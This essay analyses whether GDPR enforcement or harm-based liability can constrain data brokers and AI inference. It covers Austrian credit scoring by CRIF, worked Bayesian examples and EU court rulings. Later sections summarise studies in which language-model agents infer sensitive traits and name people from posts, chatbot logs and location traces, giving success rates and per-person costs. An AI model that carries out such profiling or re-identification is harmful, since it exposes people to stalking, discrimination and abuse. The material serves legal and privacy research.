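# Can GDPR enforcement constrain data brokers and AI inference, and what would liability for harm add?

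## Data brokers, inferred data and the parts of the GDPR that govern them

A data broker is a company that collects or infers personal data about people it mostly has no dealings with, and sells or licenses the data. Some of what brokers sell is inferred data, meaning a statement or score about a person calculated from other data, such as a likely income, a probable interest in diabetes products or a credit risk. The person never supplied it and often does not know it exists. In the European Union, the main law on this trade is the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people rights against the companies that hold data about them, lets national regulators fine those companies, and lets people sue for damage caused by a violation of the regulation.

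Critics of the trade disagree about what is wrong with this arrangement and recommend different remedies, though their positions are compatible. In *Data Brokers and European Digital Legislation*, the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier (2023) argues that most commercial trading in personal data already breaks the GDPR and that the problem is largely enforcement. If so, regulators with more money and better information could do a great deal under existing law. Ignacio Cofone (2023), in *The Privacy Fallacy*, argues that privacy laws aim at the wrong thing and that companies should be liable for the harm their use of data causes, even when they followed the rules. On his view, even perfect enforcement of the current rules would leave many people unable to claim for their losses.

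### What brokers buy, infer and sell

In December 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, ordered nine data brokers to explain where they got their data, what they did with them and whether people could see or correct them. The FTC's *Data Brokers* (2014) summarises the answers. The data volumes it gives are long out of date, but its description of how the trade works is still useful, and Ruschemeier draws on it for her account.

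The nine companies took data from government records such as bankruptcy filings and voter registrations, from social media and other public pages, and from businesses that passed on purchase histories and warranty registrations. But they got most of their data from other brokers. Seven of the nine supplied one another, so a consumer looking for the origin of a record would have had to trace it back through a series of companies, which the FTC considered virtually impossible. Ruschemeier adds newer sources, including wearables, home assistants and connected apps, whose users mostly do not realise what data they are producing.

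The brokers added what the FTC called derived data to these records. For example, they inferred an interest in boating from a boating licence, and loyalty to Ford from the purchase of two Fords. They then sorted people into categories. Some were fairly harmless, such as "Dog Owner", but others included "Expectant Parent", "Diabetes Interest" and "Rural Everlasting", a group of single people over 66 with little education and little wealth. One company had 3,000 such segments for nearly every consumer in the United States.

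Five of the nine brokers sold marketing products, such as email addresses and scores that ranked a client's customers by how likely they were to buy. Four sold what the industry calls risk mitigation products, which let a lender verify an applicant's identity or warn it that a Social Security number has recently been linked to many different addresses. Three ran websites where anyone could look up a neighbour or an old friend. Ruschemeier names banks, insurance companies and governments among the buyers.

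Some of this helps the people in the files, as the FTC acknowledged, particularly when it is used for fraud checks. But a record made for one purpose can be used for a quite different one. The FTC (2014) gave the example of a category called "Biker Enthusiasts", which a dealer could use to offer discounts on motorcycles and an insurer could treat as a sign of risky behaviour.

Google and Meta also hold enormous profiles and make inferences, but Ruschemeier's *In the Shadows* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) keeps them outside the core definition of a data broker because they collect most of their data directly from their own users. Platform users have an account, can read the privacy policy and can leave, while the people in a broker's files have no account to cancel. California's data broker law uses much the same test (no direct relationship with the consumer) and requires brokers to register. The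 EU has no such register, and the GDPR does not mention data brokers. The boundary is also less clear than it was when the typical broker sold postal addresses. Experian, for instance, is a broker, a credit agency and a seller of data analysis.

### A file in Austria

CRIF GmbH is a credit reference agency that sells estimates of whether people are likely to pay. According to *Secret scoring join CRIF class action now*, which the privacy organisation noyb published in June 2026, CRIF holds the name, date of birth and address of almost every adult in Austria. An adult who has always paid the bills may be on file without having heard of CRIF or given it these details. The address probably came from an address publisher such as AZ Direct, which supplies addresses for advertising mail. When this person applies for a mobile phone contract, the operator can ask CRIF for a score between 250 and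 700. CRIF has no financial information on about 90% of the people on file and calculates their scores from age, gender and address. Its customers include the mobile operators Magenta and Drei, Erste Bank, the online retailer Zalando and the payment company Klarna.

noyb is suing CRIF, so this is an opponent's account, and CRIF called an earlier suit baseless, as the title of BIIA's *CRIF Austria says injunction action by noyb Austria is without merit* makes plain. On the main facts the two sides seem to be close. In noyb's *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* (2025), an analysis of the files that some 2,400 people had obtained from the agency, noyb quotes CRIF's own admission that it has no information on income and assets. What they dispute is whether any of this is legal.

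### Which data and which companies the GDPR covers

The GDPR applies to personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. The information need not be correct. Ruschemeier points out on Verfassungsblog that a company is still handling someone's personal data when it assigns them to the wrong age group or wrongly infers that they have a disease. A CRIF score is therefore personal data whether or not it predicts anything.

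This definition is under negotiation. In 2025 the European Commission proposed that a person should not count as identifiable for a company that cannot itself identify them. The Austrian Datenschutzbehörde's *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03 25* (2025) outlines the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they would keep the existing wording. They still have to settle the matter with the European Parliament.

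Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how personal data are processed. A chain of data sales usually has several controllers. AZ Direct is a controller when it compiles and sells addresses, CRIF when it scores people, and the phone operator when it uses the score. A company that only brings buyers and sellers of data together may not be a controller. Datarade, a German data marketplace, maintains that it does not process the data traded there. If so, Ruschemeier observes, its business would fall outside the GDPR.

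### When a company may use the data

A controller needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data. Article 6 offers six: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. Vital interests and public tasks have little to do with commercial data trading. A contract does not help a broker, since the person whose data is sold is not a party to the sale. Consent fails because someone who accepts a website's terms cannot know who will buy the data later. Ruschemeier argues that informed consent would require telling people in advance about the buyers, their purposes and any further resale.

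That leaves legitimate interests, the basis that brokers rely on in practice and that CRIF claims. To use it, a company must have a lawful interest, which can be purely commercial. The processing must be necessary for that interest, and the person's interests and rights must not outweigh it. Ruschemeier thinks that most data trading easily passes the first test but fails on necessity, because brokers collect as much as they can for buyers they do not yet know.

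Courts have allowed some of this trade, however. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that a mobile phone company may pass customer data to the credit agency Schufa, because this helps catch fraudsters who take out many contracts within days to obtain the handsets. heise online's *BGH* reports that the ruling does not apply to every industry or type of contract.

Purpose limitation, a principle in Article 5, is a further obstacle. A company that collected data for one purpose generally may not reuse them for an incompatible one. Several Austrian cases against CRIF were decided on this principle in 2026. noyb's *Supreme Court* (2026) reports that, in the view of Austria's highest civil court, a credit agency may not collect data from an address publisher that processes them for marketing. noyb presents this as a broad victory, but according to *Bonitätsscoring ohne Anhaltspunkte* (2026),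 from the German news site heise online, the same court allows credit scoring without any information on how people pay and objects only to the trade in addresses.

Stricter rules apply to special category data. Article 9 forbids processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. It also forbids processing genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban has exceptions, such as explicit consent or data that the person has manifestly made public, but legitimate interest is not one of them. If a segment like "Diabetes Interest" counts as health data, the broker therefore cannot rely on legitimate interest, its usual legal basis.

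### What people can find out and demand

Because brokers get personal data from sources other than the people it describes, Article 14 requires them to notify those people. The notice must state who the controller is, its purpose and legal basis for using the data, what kinds of data the controller holds and where they came from. It is due within a month, or sooner if the company discloses the data to someone else before then. According to the legal commentary *Information to Be Provided Where Personal Data Have Not Been Obtained*, a company that receives data from another body must send this notice even if the earlier holder has already informed the person, so each broker in a chain must send its own.

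Few people get them. Article 14 contains an exception for cases in which informing people would take disproportionate effort, and CRIF, by noyb's account, argues that notifying everyone would be too cumbersome. The exception matters more than its place in the text suggests, since a person who has never heard of a company will not send it a request, and the other individual rights begin with a request:

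- Access (Article 15): the person can demand a copy of the data, along with their purposes, their recipients and any available information about their source.
- Erasure (Article 17): the company must delete data that it no longer needs or that it processed unlawfully, subject to exceptions.
- Objection (Article 21): a person can object to processing that rests on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds to continue. Against direct marketing the right is absolute.

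The company normally has one month to respond, and may not charge for it.

### Fines, damages and organisations that sue

Each member state has a supervisory authority, a national regulator that handles complaints, investigates and can order a company to stop. It can also impose fines, but none of the money goes to the people whose data was involved. Article 83 sets two ceilings for these fines. For breaches of the more administrative duties, such as keeping records or appointing a data protection officer, the limit is 10 million euros or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the basic principles, of Articles 6 and 9 or of people's rights, it is 20 million euros or 4%, whichever is higher. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover is above 500 million euros, so under the 4% limit a company with a turnover of 2 billion euros could be fined up to 80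 million. A small broker with a turnover of 5 million could in theory be fined four times its turnover, although the GDPR also requires fines to be proportionate.

Under Article 82, anyone who has suffered damage because of an infringement of the GDPR can claim compensation from the controller, including for non-material damage such as distress or loss of control over their data. Few people will go to court over a single credit score, so Article 80 lets them authorise a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf and, where national law permits, to claim damages for them. Member states may also let such organisations act without anyone's mandate, but not to claim compensation. In its case against CRIF, noyb is using the procedure in a separate EU directive on representative actions, which are lawsuits that a qualified organisation brings for many consumers at once.

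### Two meanings of accountability

Lawyers use "accountability" in two senses here. One is the principle in Article 5(2), which obliges a controller to comply with the data protection principles and to be able to demonstrate it. A broker meets this duty largely with records of what it does, a written weighing of interests and proof that it sent its notices. The Austrian Datenschutzbehörde applies the same duty of proof to processing with AI tools. The duty is a real burden, because a broker that cannot show a legal basis is in breach. But it concerns the company's conduct, so a company that proves it followed the rules has met its duty under Article 5(2), whatever happened to the person afterwards.

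Cofone means being answerable for the result. In a 2025 essay, *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy*, he compares this to driving. Traffic law sets speed limits and requires working headlights, but a driver who obeys every rule and still hurts someone can be liable for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. If a driver goes through thick fog at exactly the speed limit and hits a cyclist, the court will ask whether a careful driver would have slowed down. Cofone argues that lawmakers cannot foresee every danger, so someone has to judge afterwards. He thinks this is especially true of inferences, because people who agree to share their location cannot predict what a company will conclude from it.

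Suppose that CRIF had bought its addresses from a lawful source, notified everyone and documented its interests, but a reliable payer was still refused a phone contract because of a low score. If heise online has read the Austrian court correctly, the score could well be lawful, and Article 82 gives no damages without an infringement. Under a negligence standard, a court could still ask whether CRIF was careless in selling a judgement about someone's reliability based on age, gender and address.

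The comparison makes European law look more mechanical than it is. Cofone's examples of rule-breaking are a missing impact assessment and a missing data protection officer, but the GDPR also contains open standards such as fairness, accuracy and the weighing of interests. CRIF lost in Austria on a principle that cannot be applied by checklist. Driving is also an easy case because the cyclist knows about the injury and can usually find the driver, whereas someone a phone company turns down may never learn that a score existed.

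In the Austrian example, notice depends on CRIF providing it, and people can use their rights of access and objection only if they have somehow heard of CRIF. A fine depends on the regulator, and damages depend on someone being willing to sue. One can therefore test whether the GDPR can constrain the trade by asking, at each step from the first sale of an address to the last court judgment, whether the step stops a harmful inference, who must act for it to work, and who pays if it fails.

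## How brokers and AI systems infer facts about people

A broker can estimate how a person votes, even if that person has never told anyone, by comparing them with people whose vote it knows. This comparison is one step in an inference pipeline, which involves collecting, linking, modelling, scoring, and selling or using data. Brokers publish little about the middle steps, but any company that predicts traits statistically has to take them in some form. In a hypothetical example, a broker sells political parties lists of likely supporters, and its files include Marta, who has never disclosed which party she prefers.

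### From a magazine subscription to a score

The broker first buys a record of Marta's magazine subscription and the location points that a weather app recorded on her phone. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) describes a trade in timestamped coordinates, recorded more than once a minute, which brokers sell as anonymous after removing only the direct identifiers. One dataset that journalists examined held over 50 billion points from 12 million US smartphones. At this stage Marta's broker stores raw records, which she would recognise if she saw them. The publisher and the app company keep their own copies.

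The subscription is listed under a name and a postal address, but the location points are listed only under a device number. To match them, the broker looks for something they share, such as an email address, or checks whether the phone is at the subscriber's address overnight. It then stores a combined profile, of which the publisher and the app company each have only their own part. A wrong match puts a stranger's habits into Marta's file and carries the mistake into every later calculation.

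For training, the broker needs data on people whose party preference it already knows, perhaps from a survey. It works out which traits are more common among the party's supporters than among everyone else, and stores the result as a set of rates or weights. These describe groups and need not contain anyone's name. Marta does not have to be in the training sample. Outsiders, including the broker's customers, rarely see this step.

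In scoring, the broker applies the rates to everyone on file, including Marta. It stores a new item next to her name, such as "61%" or "likely supporter", which she never supplied and would not recognise. When the broker sells the list, the party's campaign office receives the label, usually without the records behind it. At most, Marta sees a leaflet. If the broker later changes or deletes the original label, the campaign office still has its copy.

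### How two weak clues become a prediction

Suppose that 20% of people support the party. Half of its supporters subscribe to a certain kind of magazine, as do 20% of everyone else. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a subscriber is a supporter. It divides the share of people who are both by the share of people who subscribe:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.10 / 0.26 ≈ 38%

Marta's phone also shows regular visits to a certain kind of shop. Assume that this trait is exactly as common as the subscription in each group, and that within each group the two are independent. A quarter of supporters then have both traits, against 4% of the others:

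(0.25 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8) = 0.05 / 0.082 ≈ 61%

Neither clue is political, and with only one of them Marta would probably support someone else, but together they make her a likely supporter. Real traits tend to overlap (people who read the magazine may well go to the shop because of it), so a second clue normally adds less than it does in this example.

Now suppose Marta is in the training sample after all, because she once answered a survey. The sample has 10,000 people, including 2,000 supporters. Marta is one of the supporters and has both traits. She asks the broker to delete her record from the sample.

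| | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters with the first trait | 1,000 of 2,000 (50.00%) | 999 of 1,999 (49.97%) |
| Others with the first trait | 1,600 of 8,000 (20.00%) | 1,600 of 8,000 (20.00%) |
| Estimate for someone with one trait | 38.46% | 38.44% |
| Estimate for someone with both traits | 60.98% | 60.94% |

The broker can still score Marta's neighbours. If it still has her two traits, or gets them again later, it can score her too, with practically the same result. To change the estimates, many people would have to leave, and disproportionately from one group. If 500 of the 1,000 supporters with the first trait left and everyone else stayed, the estimate for one trait would fall from 38% to 24%.

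Deleting Marta's own profile has a much larger effect on her. Without the records of her subscription and shop visits, the broker can't distinguish her from anyone else, and its best estimate returns to 20%. The estimate stays there until the broker buys the same records again, perhaps from another broker.

### Inference from ordinary writing

Marta's broker needed thousands of people with a known party preference before it could score anyone. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, needs no such sample because it has already learned many of the relevant associations from its training text. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive test of this kind of inference. In one example, GPT-4 inferred that a writer lived in Melbourne from a comment about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn".

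"Beyond Memorization: Violating Privacy via Inference with Large Language Models" tested nine models on comments from 520 public Reddit profiles, asking them to infer eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' labels in 85.5% of cases, ranging from about 63% for income to 98% for sex. After a commercial tool removed place names and other obvious clues, GPT-4 still matched the location label about 55% of the time, down from 86%. The researchers labeled the profiles by reading them with the help of search engines, and did not check the labels with the people who wrote the comments. They also picked forums where people tend to reveal such things.

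Later work made the process cheaper and more automatic. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits the job among four agents that fetch posts, extract details and resolve contradictions. Using GPT-4, the system profiled a Twitter user in about 30 seconds for $0.59, a task that would take a person roughly an hour. With GPT-5, around 90% of the attributes it inferred about 220 Twitter users were correct, although another language model judged the results for the celebrities among them. The system also produced an average of 86 attributes for each of 250 Reddit users, but there was no answer key to check them against. More than half of these attributes were sensitive, such as health conditions or family troubles.

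Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had more reliable data to check inferences against, because their participants filled in a survey. The study covered 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who donated their complete ChatGPT histories. The researchers removed every message in which a model had detected an explicit statement about the user's identity, then asked an openly available model, Llama 3.3, to infer country, gender and age group from the rest. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds; a perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common answer. The researchers also tried to infer which party 212 of the Indian participants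 had preferred in the 2024 election. The best score was 0.52, one of the weakest results in the study.

Party preference seems easier to infer in the United States. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used arguments by 3,511 members of a debating website who had stated their party, and comments by about 2,000 Reddit users whose party the researchers inferred from their activity in a conservative or a Democratic forum. From texts on non-political subjects alone, GPT-4o scored 0.69 on the debating site and 0.80 on Reddit, where random guessing would score 0.5. As in Marta's case, the gain came largely from combining clues. A Reddit user's comments in a single forum gave a score of only 0.61. Posts about religion, economics and health were more revealing than posts about sports or music.

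But these scores do not carry over directly to a broker's list. Both samples were about half Republican and half Democratic, and the Reddit users were committed enough to win approval in a partisan forum. If half of the population supported Marta's party, her two traits would imply an 86% chance that she supports it, instead of 61%. A model would therefore mislabel more people when a broker uses it to find supporters of a smaller party than it does in a balanced test.

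### Attaching a name

An inference is worth more to a buyer who knows whom it is about. Matching an inference to a person used to require a shared identifier, such as an email address, or several hours of work by a skilled investigator. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether language models can make the match without either.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent with web search on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a description of each person. It correctly named 226 of them (67%), and nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. In a larger test, the researchers tried to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among some 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Their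 method found 45% of them while keeping 99% of its answers correct, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical technique. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn pages are easier to find than average, since they are not trying to hide. Using only what Reddit users had written about films, the researchers could match just 2.8% of users at the same level of reliability.

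Location traces give similar results. Thees and colleagues recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone location data around their real homes and workplaces, modelled on a broker's dataset. Their AI agents worked out where each phone was at night and during working hours, looked up the addresses, and checked the federal building register for the number of households at each. The agents then searched directories and company websites for a name. They named 18 people correctly and one wrongly, at an average of 17 minutes and $2.24 per person. By the researchers' own check, only 25 of the 43 could be identified from public sources. The rest had too little public information about them or shared an address with too many others.

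The newest and broadest test, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), also shows how much identification depends on that footprint. Wen and Li wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, and tested 15 model configurations on them. The best five named 47% to 48% of the people. Three models named 15% to 28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training, which no broker can delete. On 1,250 real interviews with a wider range of people, however, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%.

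*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested whether a provider could recognise who wrote chatbot prompts sent through an anonymising service. The provider could link at least one conversation for 50–75% of users in one dataset and for about 10% in another. But it also accepted one in ten false matches, which is far too many for someone searching among millions of people.

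### Other people's data

Lawyers call data relational when one person's information also reveals something about others. One way this happens is through patterns in strangers' data, such as the rates from 10,000 strangers that were used to make predictions about Marta. Cofone points out that recommender systems on TikTok or Instagram work this way, and that even someone who has never used a platform is not anonymous to it, because similar people have used it.

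Data about one person can also describe another specific person. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's podcast *Is Our Privacy Law Ready for the Age of AI?*, Cofone gives the example of 23andMe, which analysed customers' DNA for ancestry and disease risks. Hackers who broke into the company also obtained probabilistic information about customers' relatives who had never sent in a sample or agreed to anything.

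### The category-error argument

Cofone's *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* (2026) responds to an article by Chinmayi Sharma, Thomas Kadri and Sam Adler on abusers who use data brokers to find their victims. Cofone argues that opt-out and deletion rules rest on a "category error" because they regulate data transactions, while much of the harm comes from the ability to produce knowledge.

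Rules that rely on deletion requests assume that harm comes from disclosing a record, so removing the record prevents the harm. But a broker that has deleted everything a victim asked it to delete may still be able to work out where she probably lives from her relatives' records, her employment data and signals from her devices. The patterns it uses come from the whole population, and no individual can withdraw them. In Cofone's view, larger fines and faster responses to requests would therefore improve compliance but leave brokers able to make these inferences. He accepts that enforcement may also be too weak, but he favours continuing duties on brokers to watch for a victim's data reappearing, suppress indirect clues to her identity and alert others in the supply chain.

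He adds that an inference can harm someone even if it is false. An abuser who buys five possible addresses, one of them correct, has a much shorter search. A broker that wrongly concludes from someone's purchases that they have HIV or have had an abortion has created a new means of hurting them.

The pipeline routinely produces false inferences. In the training sample of 10,000, 820 people would have both of Marta's traits, and 320 of them would not support the party. A broker that sold all 820 as likely supporters would be wrong about nearly two in five. The errors can also fall repeatedly on the same groups. Zaman and Garimella found that the model treated technical subjects as a sign of a male user and fluent English as a sign of an American one. It classed 165 of 360 women as men, placed roughly half of the Pakistanis in another country, often the United States or Britain, and recognised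 none of the 59 users aged 45 or over as being that old. Removing what people had openly written about themselves did not prevent these errors, and may have taken away some of the evidence that would have counteracted them. Someone who wants to correct a false inference faces a similar problem, because the obvious way to do so is to disclose the true fact.

### Where removing records is enough

Marta's case supports only part of Cofone's argument. Deleting her from the training sample achieved nothing, but without her two traits, the broker could give only the estimate for everyone. Even with an excellent model, a broker needs some information about Marta, or about someone connected to her, to infer anything specific about her. Deletion fails if the broker gets that information back or can use other information instead, and how often this happens is an empirical question.

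In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether deleting revealing posts from Reddit histories prevents inference. Their system infers a person's age or sex and lists the posts it relied on, typically about 3% of the history. For 30 users whose attributes it had inferred correctly, they deleted those posts and ran the analysis again. The system was still right in 73.3% of cases, compared with 88.3% after they deleted the same number of random posts, so part of the drop probably had nothing to do with which posts were missing. In synthetic profiles with far fewer posts, the system was right in 66.4% of cases after targeted deletion, which worked best for location, place of birth, income and sex. Thirty users is a small sample, and almost everything people write contains clues to their age and sex. A rarer fact that someone mentioned only once should be easier to remove.

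In other situations, removing a record can be enough. Cofone concedes one such case, in which an abuser finds a victim's current address on a broker's website. Removing the address from every such site would force the abuser to find the victim another way, which may keep the victim safe. Thees and colleagues' agents needed a location trace to start. For people like their volunteers, a broker that never obtained the trace, or deleted it before selling it, would have prevented the whole attack.

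The phrase "category error" therefore overstates the difference between regulating records and regulating the ability to infer. The continuing duties that Cofone supports are also largely rules about records. They differ from an ordinary deletion request mainly because they last and apply to the other companies in the chain. A deletion right that did both would prevent many inferences, including the one in Marta's case.

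Deleting stored data might not stop CRIF's credit scores, most of which rest only on age, gender and address. A phone company that asks for a score presumably has to identify the applicant, most likely by name, date of birth and address. Even if CRIF had deleted the applicant's file, it could calculate the same score from the details in the next query. To prevent that, a rule would have to apply to the scoring itself.

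## Which inferences the GDPR covers

The GDPR applies to scoring itself, but how strictly depends on how a court classifies the score. A score that counts as personal data needs a legal basis, and the person scored can ask to see it. If the score also reveals a sensitive trait, Article 9 forbids it unless an exception applies. If it amounts to an automated decision, Article 22 restricts it and the person can demand an explanation. The regulation leaves much of this classification open. Most of the answers come from the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law when national courts ask it to. The national courts then decide the case.

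### Personal data, and for whom

In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland wanted to see his marked exam script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts, if they relate to the person through their content, purpose or effect. A score attached to a named person fits this description. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that Austrian courts have applied the same reading to estimates of which party people favour. Marta's 61% is therefore personal data. The share of a party's supporters who read a certain magazine is not personal data, because it doesn't relate to any particular reader.

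Pseudonymised data, which carry a code instead of a name, are harder to classify. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that winds up failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments and passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte under codes. According to the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as *EDPS v SRB*, pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case. If Deloitte had no realistic way of finding out who wrote a comment, the comment might not be personal data for Deloitte. It was still personal data for the Board, which had to tell people about the transfer. The Court reasoned that this duty begins when the Board collects the data, so it depends on whom the Board can identify then. The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal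 data in the same way as the GDPR.

For a broker that sells location traces under device numbers, the question is therefore whether the buyer has realistic means of identifying people. In *Breyer* (2016), a case about internet addresses, the Court excluded means that the law prohibits or that would take disproportionate time, money or labour. What counts as disproportionate changes with technology, and now that AI agents like those of Thees and colleagues can cheaply name the people behind some traces, a buyer can no longer easily argue that the effort is disproportionate. *EDPS v SRB* also builds on earlier rulings in which data that did not allow their holder to identify anyone became personal once the holder made them available to someone who could. A broker therefore cannot safely rely on its own inability to identify people if its customers can.

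### Sensitive traits

Marta's label concerns her political opinion, which Article 9 protects. Two rulings settled how far that protection extends to inferred traits. In *OT* (2022), a Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare private interests, and the state ethics commission would have published the declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers can often deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it. The Court held that publishing data from which people can deduce a sensitive trait counts as processing special category data. It reasoned that the GDPR's strict protection for such data would otherwise fail whenever the disclosure was indirect.

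*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) extended this to tracking. Germany's competition authority had barred Meta from combining people's Facebook activity with their activity on other websites and apps without their consent. The Court ruled that if a visit to another site can reveal a sensitive trait, as a visit to a gay dating site might, Meta processes special category data when it records the visit and links it to an account. This applies even if the conclusion is wrong or Meta did not want to draw it. If Meta collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole batch under the GDPR's ban. Visiting a site does not make the visit "manifestly public", so a tracker can seldom use the exception for data that people have clearly made public themselves.

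Neither ruling settles how probable the deduction has to be. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024) the Court treated orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data even though customers may be buying for someone else. The deduction therefore need not be certain, but the Court did not say how likely it must be. A broker that writes "likely supporter" next to Marta's name has made the deduction itself and can hardly deny that the record is about politics. Her magazine subscription is less clear, because on its own it implied only a 38% chance that she supports the party.

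Read literally, *OT* could cover a great deal of ordinary text. GPT-4o could distinguish Republicans from Democrats fairly well from posts about other subjects. If that makes the posts special category data, most online forums contain a lot of it. Authorities are unlikely to enforce the ban that far, and a court will probably have to limit it at some point. Companies may also never consider whether their data falls into a special category. In a ruling on a fine over party affinities, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), noted that the company had wrongly treated the affinities as non-personal data and so never checked Article 9.

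### Scores as automated decisions

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *SCHUFA* (2023) largely ruled out the argument, previously made by credit agencies, that they only supply a number and the bank decides. In that case, a bank had refused someone a loan, and the applicant asked the German credit agency Schufa how it had calculated the score. Schufa disclosed the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

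The Court held that calculating the score is itself the automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the agency could refuse to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen. Article 22 forbids such decisions, even if nobody objects, unless they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them or the person explicitly consents. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 the Datenschutzbehörde applied the ruling to KSV1870, an Austrian credit agency, after a consumer lost an energy contract because of its automated score.

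Much of the brokers' marketing business still falls outside Article 22, because Marta receives at most a leaflet, which affects her far less than a refusal of credit would. A bank can also avoid Article 22 by having an employee weigh the score against other information. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether the employee really does this or just follows the score.

### What the company must explain

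When a score does count as an automated decision, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because a credit agency's automated check was unfavourable. The Court held that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against her right of access. Austria could not keep a rule that normally excluded access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

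Two Austrian rulings of 11 June 2026 reduce what people can get from this right. PPC Land describes the first, in which a man asked a credit agency for his data in April 2021. He argued that the statistics behind his score were also his personal data, because the agency had chosen them based on his age and where he lived. The Federal Administrative Court agreed and gave the agency four weeks to disclose them. The Supreme Administrative Court set that decision aside. It accepted that the score is personal data, but held that general statistics which may be identical for many people do not become one person's data just because an agency uses them to calculate that person's score. It left open whether the agency must disclose them as part of an explanation under Article 15(1)(h), which was the subject of parallel proceedings.

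In the second ruling, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) applied that provision to another claimant. A mail-order company had looked up his score in April 2019, and the lower court had found that the company could automatically refuse payment by invoice or in instalments if a score was too low. In its appeal, the agency asked whether it was enough that the agency might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision. The court decided that this was not enough, because the right to an explanation requires a concrete decision that significantly affected the person, and the lower court had not established one. More than five years after his request, the man still had no explanation, although the lower court can look for such a decision when it rehears the case.

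Someone in his position may learn from the agency who asked for the score, but only the shop knows how it used the score. It may have stopped offering payment by invoice, which a customer could easily miss.

Marta's example shows what else remains hidden. Suppose she asks the broker for her data and receives her subscription record, her shop visits and the 61%. The broker assumed that 20% of people who do not support the party visit this kind of shop. If the true share is 40%, her score should be

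(0.25 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.08 × 0.8) = 0.05 / 0.114 ≈ 44%

and the broker has labelled her a supporter when she is more likely not to be one. She could not detect this error from her copy, because the 20% is a statistic about other people. An explanation of the kind the Court described in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* would help a little. It might tell her that the score would have been 38% without the shop visits, so she would know how much they count, though still not whether the broker's figure is right. For a leaflet, she would probably not be entitled even to that.

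Some courts ask for more detail when there is a concrete decision. According to PPC Land, a court in Wiesbaden ordered Schufa to disclose the individual factors behind a score of 85.96%.

### When a trained model is itself personal data

The broker's table of rates is a very simple statistical model. If a model is itself personal data, anyone who stores or uses it needs a legal basis, and people can in principle demand access to or deletion of what it contains about them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national supervisory authorities, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024 at the request of the Irish authority. In its view, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or that users could obtain such data through their queries, even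 by accident. This assessment must take into account all the means that someone might reasonably use. The developer needs documents and tests to support a claim of anonymity, and authorities decide case by case.

Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a more lenient view a few months earlier, arguing that a large language model stores relations between fragments of words and does not itself contain personal data, even if its output sometimes does. The evidence on re-identification supports the EDPB's position. Some of the models that Wen and Li tested could name people without searching the web, which would be hard to explain if the models retained nothing about them.

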